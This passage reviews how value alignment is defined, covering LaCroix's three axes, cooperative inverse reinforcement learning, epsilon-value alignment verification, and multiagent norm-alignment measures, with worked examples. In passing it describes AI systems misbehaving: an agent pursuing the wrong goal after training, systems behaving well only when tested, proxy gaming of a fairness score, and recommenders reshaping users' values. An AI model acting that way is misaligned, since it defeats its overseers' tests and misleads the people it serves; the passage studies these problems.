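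On the objectives axis, the stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which depend as much on where the police were as on where the crimes were. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have always patrolled the northern one twice as heavily and made about twice as many arrests there. The software rates the north as twice as dangerous, the department sends twice the patrols, and next year's arrests appear to confirm the forecast. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whom LaCroix quotes, calls such a program a "crime production algorithm".

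The information axis concerns who can find this out. The department may not know what data the developer used or why the software picked a particular street. It also can't check the forecasts against the true amount of crime, since many victims never call the police. Residents of the north know the least and have the least access to anyone who could correct the model.

A perfect forecast that everybody could inspect could still be misaligned on the principals axis, because the police might be content with more arrests while residents might prefer fewer searches and better street lighting. LaCroix calls everyone who builds, runs, regulates or uses a system its "shareholders", whether or not they own shares, and everyone it affects its "stakeholders". Misalignment is likely to be worst where the stakeholders are not among the shareholders, as when people live under a forecasting system they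 never asked for.

LaCroix describes the axes as orthogonal, meaning progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on another, but they do interact. A more faithful objective may require more data and a more complicated model, which is harder to inspect. Giving residents a say makes it harder to write any single objective. LaCroix therefore expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, enter more areas of life and affect a wider range of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is at the opposite extreme, with a narrow task, an objective that is easy to formalise, and few people with conflicting stakes in it. For general-purpose systems, LaCroix thinks complete alignment for everyone is an incoherent idea. This leaves institutions that can keep revising the answer, such as auditors, regulators and public consultations, to decide how much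 alignment is enough and what to give up for it.

### Does the structural definition stretch the word too far?

In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a largely favourable review of the textbook, Nyrup (2026) observes that the structural definition describes the conditions under which a class of problems can arise, not what alignment or misalignment is. The difference matters when judging a particular system, because a chess program that nobody can see inside satisfies the second condition but may still do exactly what its owner wants.

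Nyrup accepts the objectives axis, which replaces loose talk of "values" with a concrete class of problems, but has doubts about the other two. The information axis relies on an analogy with a lawyer who knows how many hours the work took and hides this from the client. An AI system may not have any information about its own workings to hide, so the analogy risks treating it too much like a person. On the principals axis, LaCroix's textbook includes harms to people who never deal with the system. Nyrup imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. This is a grave injustice, but it is odd to call it a delegation problem when part of the injustice is that nobody gave the child a role in the delegation. Nyrup suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating it as one part of a wider class of delegation problems. That would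 bring LaCroix's usage very close to Russell and Norvig's.

LaCroix also equates the information axis with inner alignment, but the two correspond only loosely. If the CoinRun experimenters had been able to read their agent's goal perfectly, there would have been no information asymmetry, and they would have known there was a problem to fix, but the agent would still have run to the end of the level.

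The paper's most pessimistic claim is that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. A benchmark would have to formalise the true objective, and anyone who could do that would use the result as the system's objective. This is a good argument against a single score for alignment with everything people care about, but it proves less than LaCroix says. People can often recognise a failure without being able to define success formally, and a check that is too slow or expensive to use in training can still be used afterwards. For example, criminologists run surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, reported or not. A city could compare the results with its arrest records to get a rough idea of how badly the records had skewed the software's output.

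### The same problems under other names

Books on AI ethics often cover the same matters without organising them around alignment. Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* (2020), a short introduction from MIT Press, has chapters on privacy, responsibility, unexplainable decisions and bias, but none on alignment. Coeckelbergh discusses machines that escape their makers' control in a chapter on superintelligence, where he compares them to Frankenstein's monster. He separately discusses whether a machine could be a moral agent, which he treats as a question of machine ethics.

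*Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, comes much closer to the technical problem. Its chapter on when automated decisions are legitimate discusses the "mismatch between target and goal", which arises when the quantity that a program predicts differs from what the decision-makers care about. A typical example is a program that predicts arrests when the decision-makers care about crime. This mismatch resembles Russell and Norvig's value alignment problem, but Barocas and colleagues use it to ask whether an institution is justified in making the decision this way at all. A better target might not be enough to justify it, because the people affected may still have no way to contest the result.

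The difference in approach is real, and there is also some hostility behind the difference in vocabulary. Nyrup explains that researchers often motivate the alignment problem with hypothetical machines far more capable than people, which many in AI ethics consider irrelevant or a distraction from harms already happening. LaCroix wants to free the term "alignment" from its association with such machines. According to its contents list, LaCroix's textbook puts superintelligence in an appendix and treats bias as a matter of objectives, transparency as a matter of information, and privacy and accountability as matters of principals.

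LaCroix's book reverses Hendrycks's arrangement, using "alignment" for nearly the whole subject rather than one part of it. Hendrycks treats alignment as one area of AI safety, and machine ethics as one half of alignment. In LaCroix's contents list, AI safety and machine ethics are both approaches to value alignment, with a chapter each. Russell and Norvig introduce value alignment in their opening chapter and leave fairness, transparency and other ethical questions to a chapter near the end.

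| Book | What it includes | What it excludes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 4th edition (2021) | A match between the objective put into a machine and people's true preferences | Whether the trained machine pursues that objective | People have true preferences, and their behaviour is evidence of them |
| Hendrycks, 1st edition (2025) | Control of a system's propensities, and machine ethics, which covers fairness and the choice of values | Monitoring, robustness (with most proxy gaming) and systemic safety | The narrow definition takes the operator as principal, and the ethical questions can wait for a separate chapter |
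| Grey and colleagues (2024) | Harmony of behaviour and decision-making with the intentions, values and goals of operators or designers | Misuse, systemic risks, and control in the sense of restraint | Operators and designers want compatible things |
| LaCroix (2025) | Any trouble from delegating tasks to AI, through objectives, information or conflicting principals | Very little, though superintelligence moves to an appendix | AI systems have no values of their own, and alignment is always relative to somebody |
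| Coeckelbergh (2020) | No chapter on alignment, but chapters on responsibility, explanation and bias | Alignment as an organising idea | Human responsibility comes first |
| Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) | The mismatch between target and goal, as a question of legitimacy | Alignment as an organising idea | A decision can be illegitimate even if the program predicts the right thing |

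## How reward learning theory defines value alignment

Russell's idea of a machine that pursues people's preferences without knowing them for certain also has a mathematical form. Reward learning is the study of how a machine can infer a reward function from what people do or say. Researchers in this field have formally defined value alignment, which lets them prove theorems about it and makes the theorems' assumptions fairly easy to see.

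*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gives the best-known of these definitions. It defines the value alignment problem as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows.

### From watching people to working with them

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's behaviour, assumes that it is at least roughly optimal, and infers the reward function that would explain it.

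Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the idea that a robot could be aligned by watching people, learning their reward function and acting on it. The first is that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function after watching them every morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the owner. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less well than someone who shows it where the spare coffee is and lets it ask about a button it doesn't recognise.

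The game therefore has two active players:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter, θ, that fixes what the human wants. The human sees θ. The robot doesn't, but both players know how likely each value was.
2. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach, because both players gain from what the robot learns.

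Suppose the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes the human chose this way would conclude only that θ is below one half, and would make 90 staples. The 92 staples would be worth 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move to gain about 4 overall. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert working alone would do it only when θ is exactly one half.

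"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a problem and its ideal solution, but not when a particular robot is aligned. The ideal is the best that the human and the robot could do if they had agreed on their policies beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program the human to follow an agreed policy.

They also write that in AI, unlike in economics, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between principal and agent, because anyone who knew the correct reward function could program it in. LaCroix instead treats objectives and information as separate axes. The CoinRun agent is a problem for the view that misalignment comes only from information asymmetry, since it was rewarded for the right thing in training and still learned to pursue something else.

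### Epsilon-value alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) object in *Value Alignment Verification* that research of this kind aims to make a robot's values converge on the human's but provides no way to check whether it has succeeded. They want to test a finished robot, so they need a definition of alignment that its policy either meets or doesn't.

Their definition uses expected return, which is the total reward a policy will collect on average from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The human's reward function supplies the numbers. A policy is ε-value aligned (epsilon-value aligned) if, in every state *s*, its return falls short of the best possible return by at most ε:

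*V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) − *V*<sub>policy</sub>(*s*) ≤ ε

Alignment is exact if ε is 0. The definition therefore allows degrees of alignment, but choosing a value of ε turns it into a yes-or-no test.

Take a world with three states. An agent begins in a start state worth 0 and then moves for good to state A, which is worth 1 per step to the human, or state B, which is worth 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. From the start state, the two choices have these returns:

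- A: 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9
- B: 0.8 × 9 = 7.2

A policy that chooses B has a gap of 1.8 in the start state. The gap is 0 in A and B because the agent has no choices left there. The policy counts as aligned if ε is 2, and as misaligned if ε is 1.

It is hard to say whether a gap of 1.8 is large. If we multiply all the rewards by 10, the gap becomes 18, although the human still prefers A to B and the agent still does the same thing. A value of ε therefore means nothing unless the scale of the rewards is specified. The gap also depends on the discount factor, and would be 19.8 in the original example if the factor were 0.99 instead of 0.9.

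Brown and colleagues notice the problem of scale, and for one of their proofs they rescale reward functions so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the factor of 10 but makes the unit depend on how bad the worst state is. Adding a pit worth −9 per step that the agent never enters would cut the rescaled gap between choosing A and B from 1.8 to 0.18. Reporting the gap as a share of the best return, here 20%, isn't much better, because adding 1 to every reward would cut the share to about 9% without changing the best choice.

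The definition ignores motives. Maria's sincere assistant would score worse for cancelling the wrong appointment, while an assistant that did everything right for bad reasons would get a perfect score. The definition is also strict because it applies "in every state", so good results in most states can't make up for a terrible policy in one. Within a single state, however, it averages over chance, so an agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B has a gap of 0.9.

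### Comparing two reward functions

Sometimes an examiner knows what reward function a robot has and wants to know whether to trust it. Requiring it to equal the human's would be much too strict. A robot that assigns 5 to A and 2 to B will go to A, as the human wants, even though its numbers are wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore require only that every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward function, *R*′, is also optimal for the human's, *R*:

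OPT(*R*′) ⊆ OPT(*R*)

They call the reward functions that pass this test the aligned reward set. In the example, the set contains every function that gives A more reward than B.

Alignment is asymmetric. A robot whose reward function favors going to A is aligned with a human who doesn't care whether it goes to A or B, but a robot whose reward function treats A and B equally is not aligned with a human who wants A. The extreme case is a robot whose reward function is 0 everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, including going to B, because every policy earns the maximum reward of 0. If it happens to go to A, its policy meets the ε definition perfectly, but its reward function is still outside the aligned set because it gives the robot no reason to choose A again.

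Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with ties, and the larger problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. An observer who sees the human choose A over B learns only that A is worth at least as much to the human as B. The rewards could be 1 and 0.8, 5 and 2, or 0 and 0. Andrew Ng and Russell acknowledged this in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they proposed selecting a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This rule picks out a single reward function but gives no evidence that the human has it.

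The ambiguity does no harm as long as the choices stay the same. But suppose the robot can now choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and a state worth 0. The human, whose rewards are 1 for A and 0.8 for B, prefers B, because the coin toss is worth only 0.5 on average. A robot with rewards of 5 and 2 prefers the coin toss, because it is worth 2.5 on average. The new choice leaves the previously aligned robot and human misaligned, though neither reward function has changed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that watching people in several environments helps to narrow down the candidate reward functions, but they expect some ambiguity to remain in all but very narrow domains.

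### A driver's test for robots

Brown and colleagues compare what they want to a driver's test, meaning a small, fixed set of questions that an examiner could put to any robot. They prove that a short test can establish exact alignment under two conditions. The robot must be rational, which here means that it always picks an action that is optimal for some reward function. The human's and the robot's reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same features, such as the colour of the square a robot is standing on. The examiner can then use any one of four kinds of question:

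- what weights the robot gives to the features
- what reward it assigns to particular states
- what return it expects from particular states and actions
- which of two courses of events it prefers

The test works because each comparison between the human's best action and a worse one sets a condition on the robot's weights. If the human's best action is A, for example, the weights must make A worth more than B. A robot is aligned if its weights meet all these conditions. Many of the conditions follow from others, so a computer can discard most of them and turn the rest into questions. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses an island where the goal gives a reward of 50, each ordinary square gives −1 and each water square gives −50. Two questions are enough to test any rational robot there. The examiner asks whether it would rather finish than visit more ordinary squares, and whether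 it would rather visit ordinary squares than water.

Passing this test guarantees alignment only on that island. An examiner who can build special test worlds needs only two to cover every world with the same states, rewards and discount factor. In both test worlds, the robot can either stay where it is for ever or accept a gamble that leads to either the human's best state or worst state. The odds are slightly worse than the human would accept in one world and slightly better than the human would need in the other. In the example with A and B, if ε is 1, a robot in B should refuse a 75% chance of A (with the start state as the other outcome) but accept an 85% chance. If the robot chooses correctly in every state, its rescaled rewards are within 0.05 of the human's, which is close enough to keep the gap below 1. Brown and colleagues count this as a test with two questions, though answering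 each one requires the robot's complete policy for a world.

They also tried a version for people who can't write down their reward function and can only say which of two simulated drives they prefer. With an artificial human whose reward function the experimenters had chosen, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

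### Why actions alone cannot prove alignment

An examiner who can only watch what the robot does cannot guarantee exact alignment. Suppose a robot goes to A 99 times in 100 and otherwise to B. An examiner who puts it in the start state 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing it choose A every time. More trials reduce this chance but never to zero, so no finite number can prove exact alignment. If the robot could report the probability of each action in each state, the examiner could determine whether it is exactly aligned in a small world by checking every state. Approximate alignment is a more realistic aim, and this robot's gap is only 0.018.

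This argument needs only a robot that acts partly at random. A system that can tell when it is being tested is a harder case. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that finite behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned system of this kind from one that behaves well only during tests. Looking inside the system would provide more evidence, but may take too much computation. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that deciding whether a neural network has a given alignment property for all possible inputs is NP-hard, even for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

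### What the definitions assume

Both definitions assume that there is a true human reward function. In the cooperative game, the human knows it from the beginning and it never changes. Brown and colleagues assume that the human either knows it or can answer questions that reveal it. For their proofs, they also assume a rational robot and shared features.

They call the shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by pointing out that features can be arbitrarily complex, including features learned by a neural network, and that some robots can now detect when their own features fail to explain what a person is telling them. The assumption of rationality seems at least as important for present-day systems, whose behaviour may not fit any single reward function except trivial ones, such as one that is 0 everywhere.

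### People who are teaching, learning or mistaken

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a robot needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate argue that every such model will be wrong to some extent, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the immediate present. A robot using such an algorithm might see somebody repeatedly put off going to the dentist and conclude that they don't care about healthy teeth.

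Researchers began relaxing the assumption of a rational human early on. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve the cooperative game, which also works if the human isn't perfectly rational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning what they like, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If the robot can assume only that the person's choices get better on average, it can learn which option is best by copying the latest choice, but no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is. In the world of A and B, the robot would learn that A is better but not whether to accept a gamble. It can recover the numbers, up to a fixed total,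 under the stronger assumption that people choose options more often the better they think they are, and that their estimates become accurate.

A robot may also go wrong by failing to notice that a person is trying to communicate with it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape X needs its next block at the side, while shape Y needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants X, but the robot is initially only 30% confident of this. If the human places a block at the side, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises the robot's confidence to no more than 46%, because someone building Y might have done the same. The robot then finishes Y. It also finishes Y if the human places a block on top, so the human cannot stop it from building Y.

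The robot can solve this by treating the human's move as a message. Somebody who wanted Y could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the person wants X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning reveals the goal in a single step for a class of games. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it will at least respond more to what people do.

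These games were long too hard to solve except in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In simulation, it reduced the human player's building actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the house. Real players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it had built the walls too high, saw the player break a single block, and lowered the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues still needed an accurate model of how people play. The true reward function was also better defined than in real life, since each goal was a complete block-by-block plan of a house.

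People can also be mistaken about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a robot for tea and tells it to climb a ladder to fetch the leaves. The user wants the good leaves from the top of the cupboard but forgets to say so, and doesn't know that the robot can't climb. The robot shouldn't follow the instructions, but it can work out what result the user expected from them and look for another way to get it. Mechergui and Sreedharan define a stated goal as misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves it but not the true goal. This has the same form as the condition for reward functions, with plans in place of optimal policies.

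In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world, and only the human's preferences are hidden. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) allows for each player to know things the other doesn't, and to take actions that affect what the other can see.

### Preferences that change or do not exist

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the human's preferences can change from one round to the next. The human knows the current preference, but the robot sees only what the human does. The paper's algorithms eventually earn on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory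 is false. So a robot that completely shares the human's objective may still fall well short of the best possible return because finding a better policy would take too much computation. This shortfall counts as misalignment under the ε definition, but probably not under Christiano's.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can't influence the preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits to learning how to help if preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. This exception is awkward because, as Großmann argues, AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them, which he calls "performative target shift". For example, a recommender might gradually give its viewers a taste for whatever it has most of. It might then have a large gap by the viewers' original reward function and none by their current one. The ε definition doesn't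 specify which of the two to use.

A more basic objection is that there may be no true reward function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone might think that staying near an ageing parent is neither better nor worse than a career abroad, and not exactly as good either. No pair of numbers can represent that judgement, so the best possible return is undefined, and so is the gap. The robot in the cooperative game is uncertain about which reward function the human has, but it assumes that one exists. *The Specification Trap* still credits these games, also called assistance games, with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, because they represent it explicitly. Building the uncertainty into the robot's objective also produces systems that defer to human correction.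 Philosophers dispute more broadly whether preferences are the right target at all.

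## How multiagent systems research measures value alignment

Reward learning theory usually involves one robot and one human, while multiagent systems research involves many agents, both programs and people, that share a market, a road network or a booking system. Whoever runs such a system often hasn't built the agents and can't look inside them, but can set the rules. Researchers therefore ask how well a rule serves a value such as equality or safety.

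### Judging the rule instead of the agent

In this multiagent systems research, a norm is a rule that somebody imposes, like a speed limit, though the word can also mean a custom that spreads by itself. Agents cannot break some norms, as when booking software refuses a second appointment on the same day. Other norms depend on detecting and fining violations. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) describes alignment as "a property of norms with respect to values".

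This definition of alignment would apply to a rule for both of Maria's assistants, such as "ask before cancelling if two appointments fit the request", rather than to the sincere assistant or the one that took the quickest option.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose choices comply with a group's norms from one whose own values are compatible with them. Because the measure leaves out motives, a norm gets the same score with either agent as long as both obey it. But the agent that merely complies may stop obeying when nobody can catch it.

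### The degree of alignment

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal account that later work builds on. It describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes which state an action leads to. For example, without income tax, paying a worker increases their money by the whole salary, but under a 20% tax the same action increases it by only 80% of the salary.

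One approach in multiagent systems research represents a value as preferences between states. Prf(*s*, *s*′) is how much a particular agent prefers state *s*′ to state *s* with respect to that value, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means indifference. Someone who values gender equality would give a positive number to a change from unequal to equal pay.

A path is a series of steps in which each one starts where the last one ended. To find the degree of alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v*, we take the paths that are possible under the norm, add up the preferences for all their steps, and divide by the number of steps:

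Algn(*n*, *v*) = (sum of Prf<sub>*v*</sub>(*s*, *s*′) over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

The result also lies between −1 and 1. A positive number means that the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative number means that it is misaligned. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their scores:

RAlgn(*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>, *v*) = Algn(*n*<sub>1</sub>, *v*) − Algn(*n*<sub>2</sub>, *v*)

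If this is positive, the first norm serves the value better. Listing every path is impractical in a large world, so Sierra and colleagues suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates both definitions for AI systems in general, except that it averages the steps within each path first and then averages the paths. This gives the same result as the original definitions only if all the paths are equally long.

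### An example with two rules

Suppose patients' AI assistants book and cancel appointments through a hospital's software. The hospital is considering two rules. Under the first, an assistant must confirm every cancellation with its user. Under the second, it may cancel at once, so that free appointments reach other patients sooner. The value is patients' health, and a hospital manager supplies the preferences. Each rule allows two paths of three steps:

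| Rule | Steps of path 1 | Steps of path 2 | Sum | Degree of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm first | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15 |
| Cancel at once | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.30 |

The relative alignment of the second rule with respect to the first is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so the hospital should let assistants cancel appointments immediately. The −0.9 comes from a step in which an assistant cancels the wrong appointment and a patient loses an urgent operation.

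### What a score of zero means

These scores measure how much a norm improves the situation, not how good the situation is. Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under a norm of always driving slowly, the car stays in the safe state, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a norm that kept the car in the accident state permanently would also score 0. Relative alignment is therefore more informative than the degree of alignment, provided both norms start from the same state.

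### Four meanings of equality

Sierra and colleagues test their definition on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a rising tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The simulated players play ten rounds. In most tests, one player always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random.

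The best norm depends on what "equality" means. For a strict egalitarian, who wants the smallest gap relative to the richer player's total, the rising tax is best in all these tests. The flat tax does no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the relative gap unchanged. Two less strict readings, which combine equality with the player's own gain, usually favour none of the three. On the fourth reading, a player wants more money regardless of equality. If that player always cooperates and the opponent chooses at random, no tax ranks first and the rising tax last.

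The definition allows the fourth preference to count as a form of equality, though few people would call it one. Sierra and colleagues say that alignment is subjective because it depends on whose preferences go into the formula.

### Searching for the best norms

Montes and Sierra turn the measure into a search. They simulate a society of 200 agents with random wealth between 0 and 100, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Four norms govern each round:

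- a tax rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest
- the share of the common fund that each fifth gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%
- the chance of catching an evader, which is at most one half
- the fine for evaders who are caught

They also redefine alignment as the expected score of the final state, which they estimate from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each. This avoids the problem with zero because it measures how good the outcome is, but it ignores everything that happens before the final state.

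Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness means punishing evaders, so its score rises from −1 to 1 with the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate rule sets and combines the better ones, then looks for the highest score. Montes and Sierra ran it for each value separately, for the product of the two scores (adjusted so that two negative scores don't make a positive one), and for the lower of the two alignments:

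| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (wealth stays as it was) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two alignments | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The rules that are best for equality lower the Gini index to about 0.025, but most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. Montes and Sierra also calculate how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among team members. Tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality. For fairness, redistribution contributes 0.45, slightly more than the 0.42 from fines.

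This is because the rules that are best for fairness take 1% from the poorest fifth and return only 2% of the common fund to it, while the middle fifth gets 42%. Evaders who fall to the bottom therefore stay there. But the poorest fifth contains 40 agents and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there too. The fairness score doesn't count them. This is proxy gaming, as with the robotic claw. Montes and Sierra note that the rules impoverish many law-abiding agents. They make the designer responsible for defining each value, and offer their analysis as a way to spot results that should make the designer reconsider.

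The simulated agents also never change their behaviour. The fairness rules tax the second-richest fifth at 72% per round, yet no honest agent starts evading taxes. Montes and Sierra left such decisions out to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason.

### Learning what people value

Somebody still has to express each value in numbers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the numbers instead. They split the task into two parts. The first is to learn what each value means in a given setting, from experts who compare two courses of action and rate how much better one serves the value. The second is to use each agent's behavior to learn how much weight it gives each value.

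In their running example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are:

- City centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, even though it does worse on the value they care about more. An observer who assumed that people always put their most important value first would misread this choice.

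Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters, who weigh professional caution against saving lives no matter what, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. The learned models predicted which of two courses of action an agent would prefer more than 99% of the time for the firefighters and at least 95% of the time for the drivers. The method also recovered the weights the firefighters gave to each value almost exactly, but it sometimes failed to do so for the drivers. One driver gave no weight to sustainability and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes, which is the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

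In this work, alignment with a value is a property of a course of action. Norms count only through their consequences, such as the different state that follows when somebody detects a violation. The learned scores could still replace a designer's definitions in a search like Montes and Sierra's. However, the simulated agents were built to weigh values exactly as the method assumes, so the results show that the method can recover such weights where they exist, but not that people have them.

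### Combining people and values

The simplest way to combine preferences across several values or several people is to average them. Sierra and colleagues point out that with averages, the result is the same whether we combine the values or the people first. With other methods, the order can matter. Suppose one person scores a step as +1 for security and −1 for privacy, and another scores it the other way round. If we take each person's worst score and then average across people, the result is −1, the lowest possible score. If we average the people's scores for each value and then take the lowest average, the result is 0, which is neutral.

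Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a town strongly prefers a change and the other half opposes it equally strongly, the average is 0, just as if nobody cared. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue that a society's value system is better understood as a set of value systems belonging to different groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents that act over many steps. They learn one shared meaning for each value, sort the agents into groups that weight the values differently, and train a policy for each group.

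With 15 simulated firefighters who had five different sets of weights, the algorithm found four or five groups, and each group's weights matched its members' preferences in about 97% of comparisons. With 28 simulated car agents, the weights matched preferences in 91% of comparisons, but the learned meaning of "comfort" matched the agents' own in only about 75%. Separate policies work well when each group can have its own car, but they help less with a tax code or a speed limit, which applies to everyone.

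The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. That may hold for some values in medicine, the example Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give. It seems doubtful for equality or fairness, because people often disagree about what these mean. Adding weighted values also requires a common scale, so anyone who accepts Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable will reject the sum.

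### Does averaging hide disasters?

In the hospital example, the rule that makes a patient miss an urgent operation scores higher. A worse outcome wouldn't change the ranking, because preferences can't go below −1. Even if the patient died, the rule would score 1.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.28, against 0.15 for the safer rule. The definition allows the manager to avoid this by giving ordinary delays much smaller numbers, so that a death outweighs thousands of them, but doesn't require it.

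The original formula gives every path equal weight, however unlikely, which exaggerates rare disasters. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and suggest giving less weight to improbable paths, but that understates rare disasters. If the path with the lost operation occurs one time in 1,000, the quick rule's score rises from 0.30 to almost 0.60. Sampling can miss the disaster altogether. If it occurs on one path in 1,000, a random sample of 500 paths has about a 61% chance of not including it.

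Disasters may also shorten the path, as when a car crashes and stops driving. Suppose a norm allows one path with a single step of −1 and another with nine steps of 0.2 each. Sierra and colleagues' formula gives (−1 + 1.8) ÷ 10 = 0.08, so the norm is slightly aligned. Barez and Torr's formula gives (−1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = −0.4, so the norm is clearly misaligned. Barez and Torr don't discuss this difference, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested their version empirically.

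Under the strict egalitarian's preferences, each step's score is the fall in inequality, so the scores along a path add up to the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. A society could go through years of extreme inequality and then recover without any effect on the total. Those years don't affect Montes and Sierra's version either, because it depends only on the final state.

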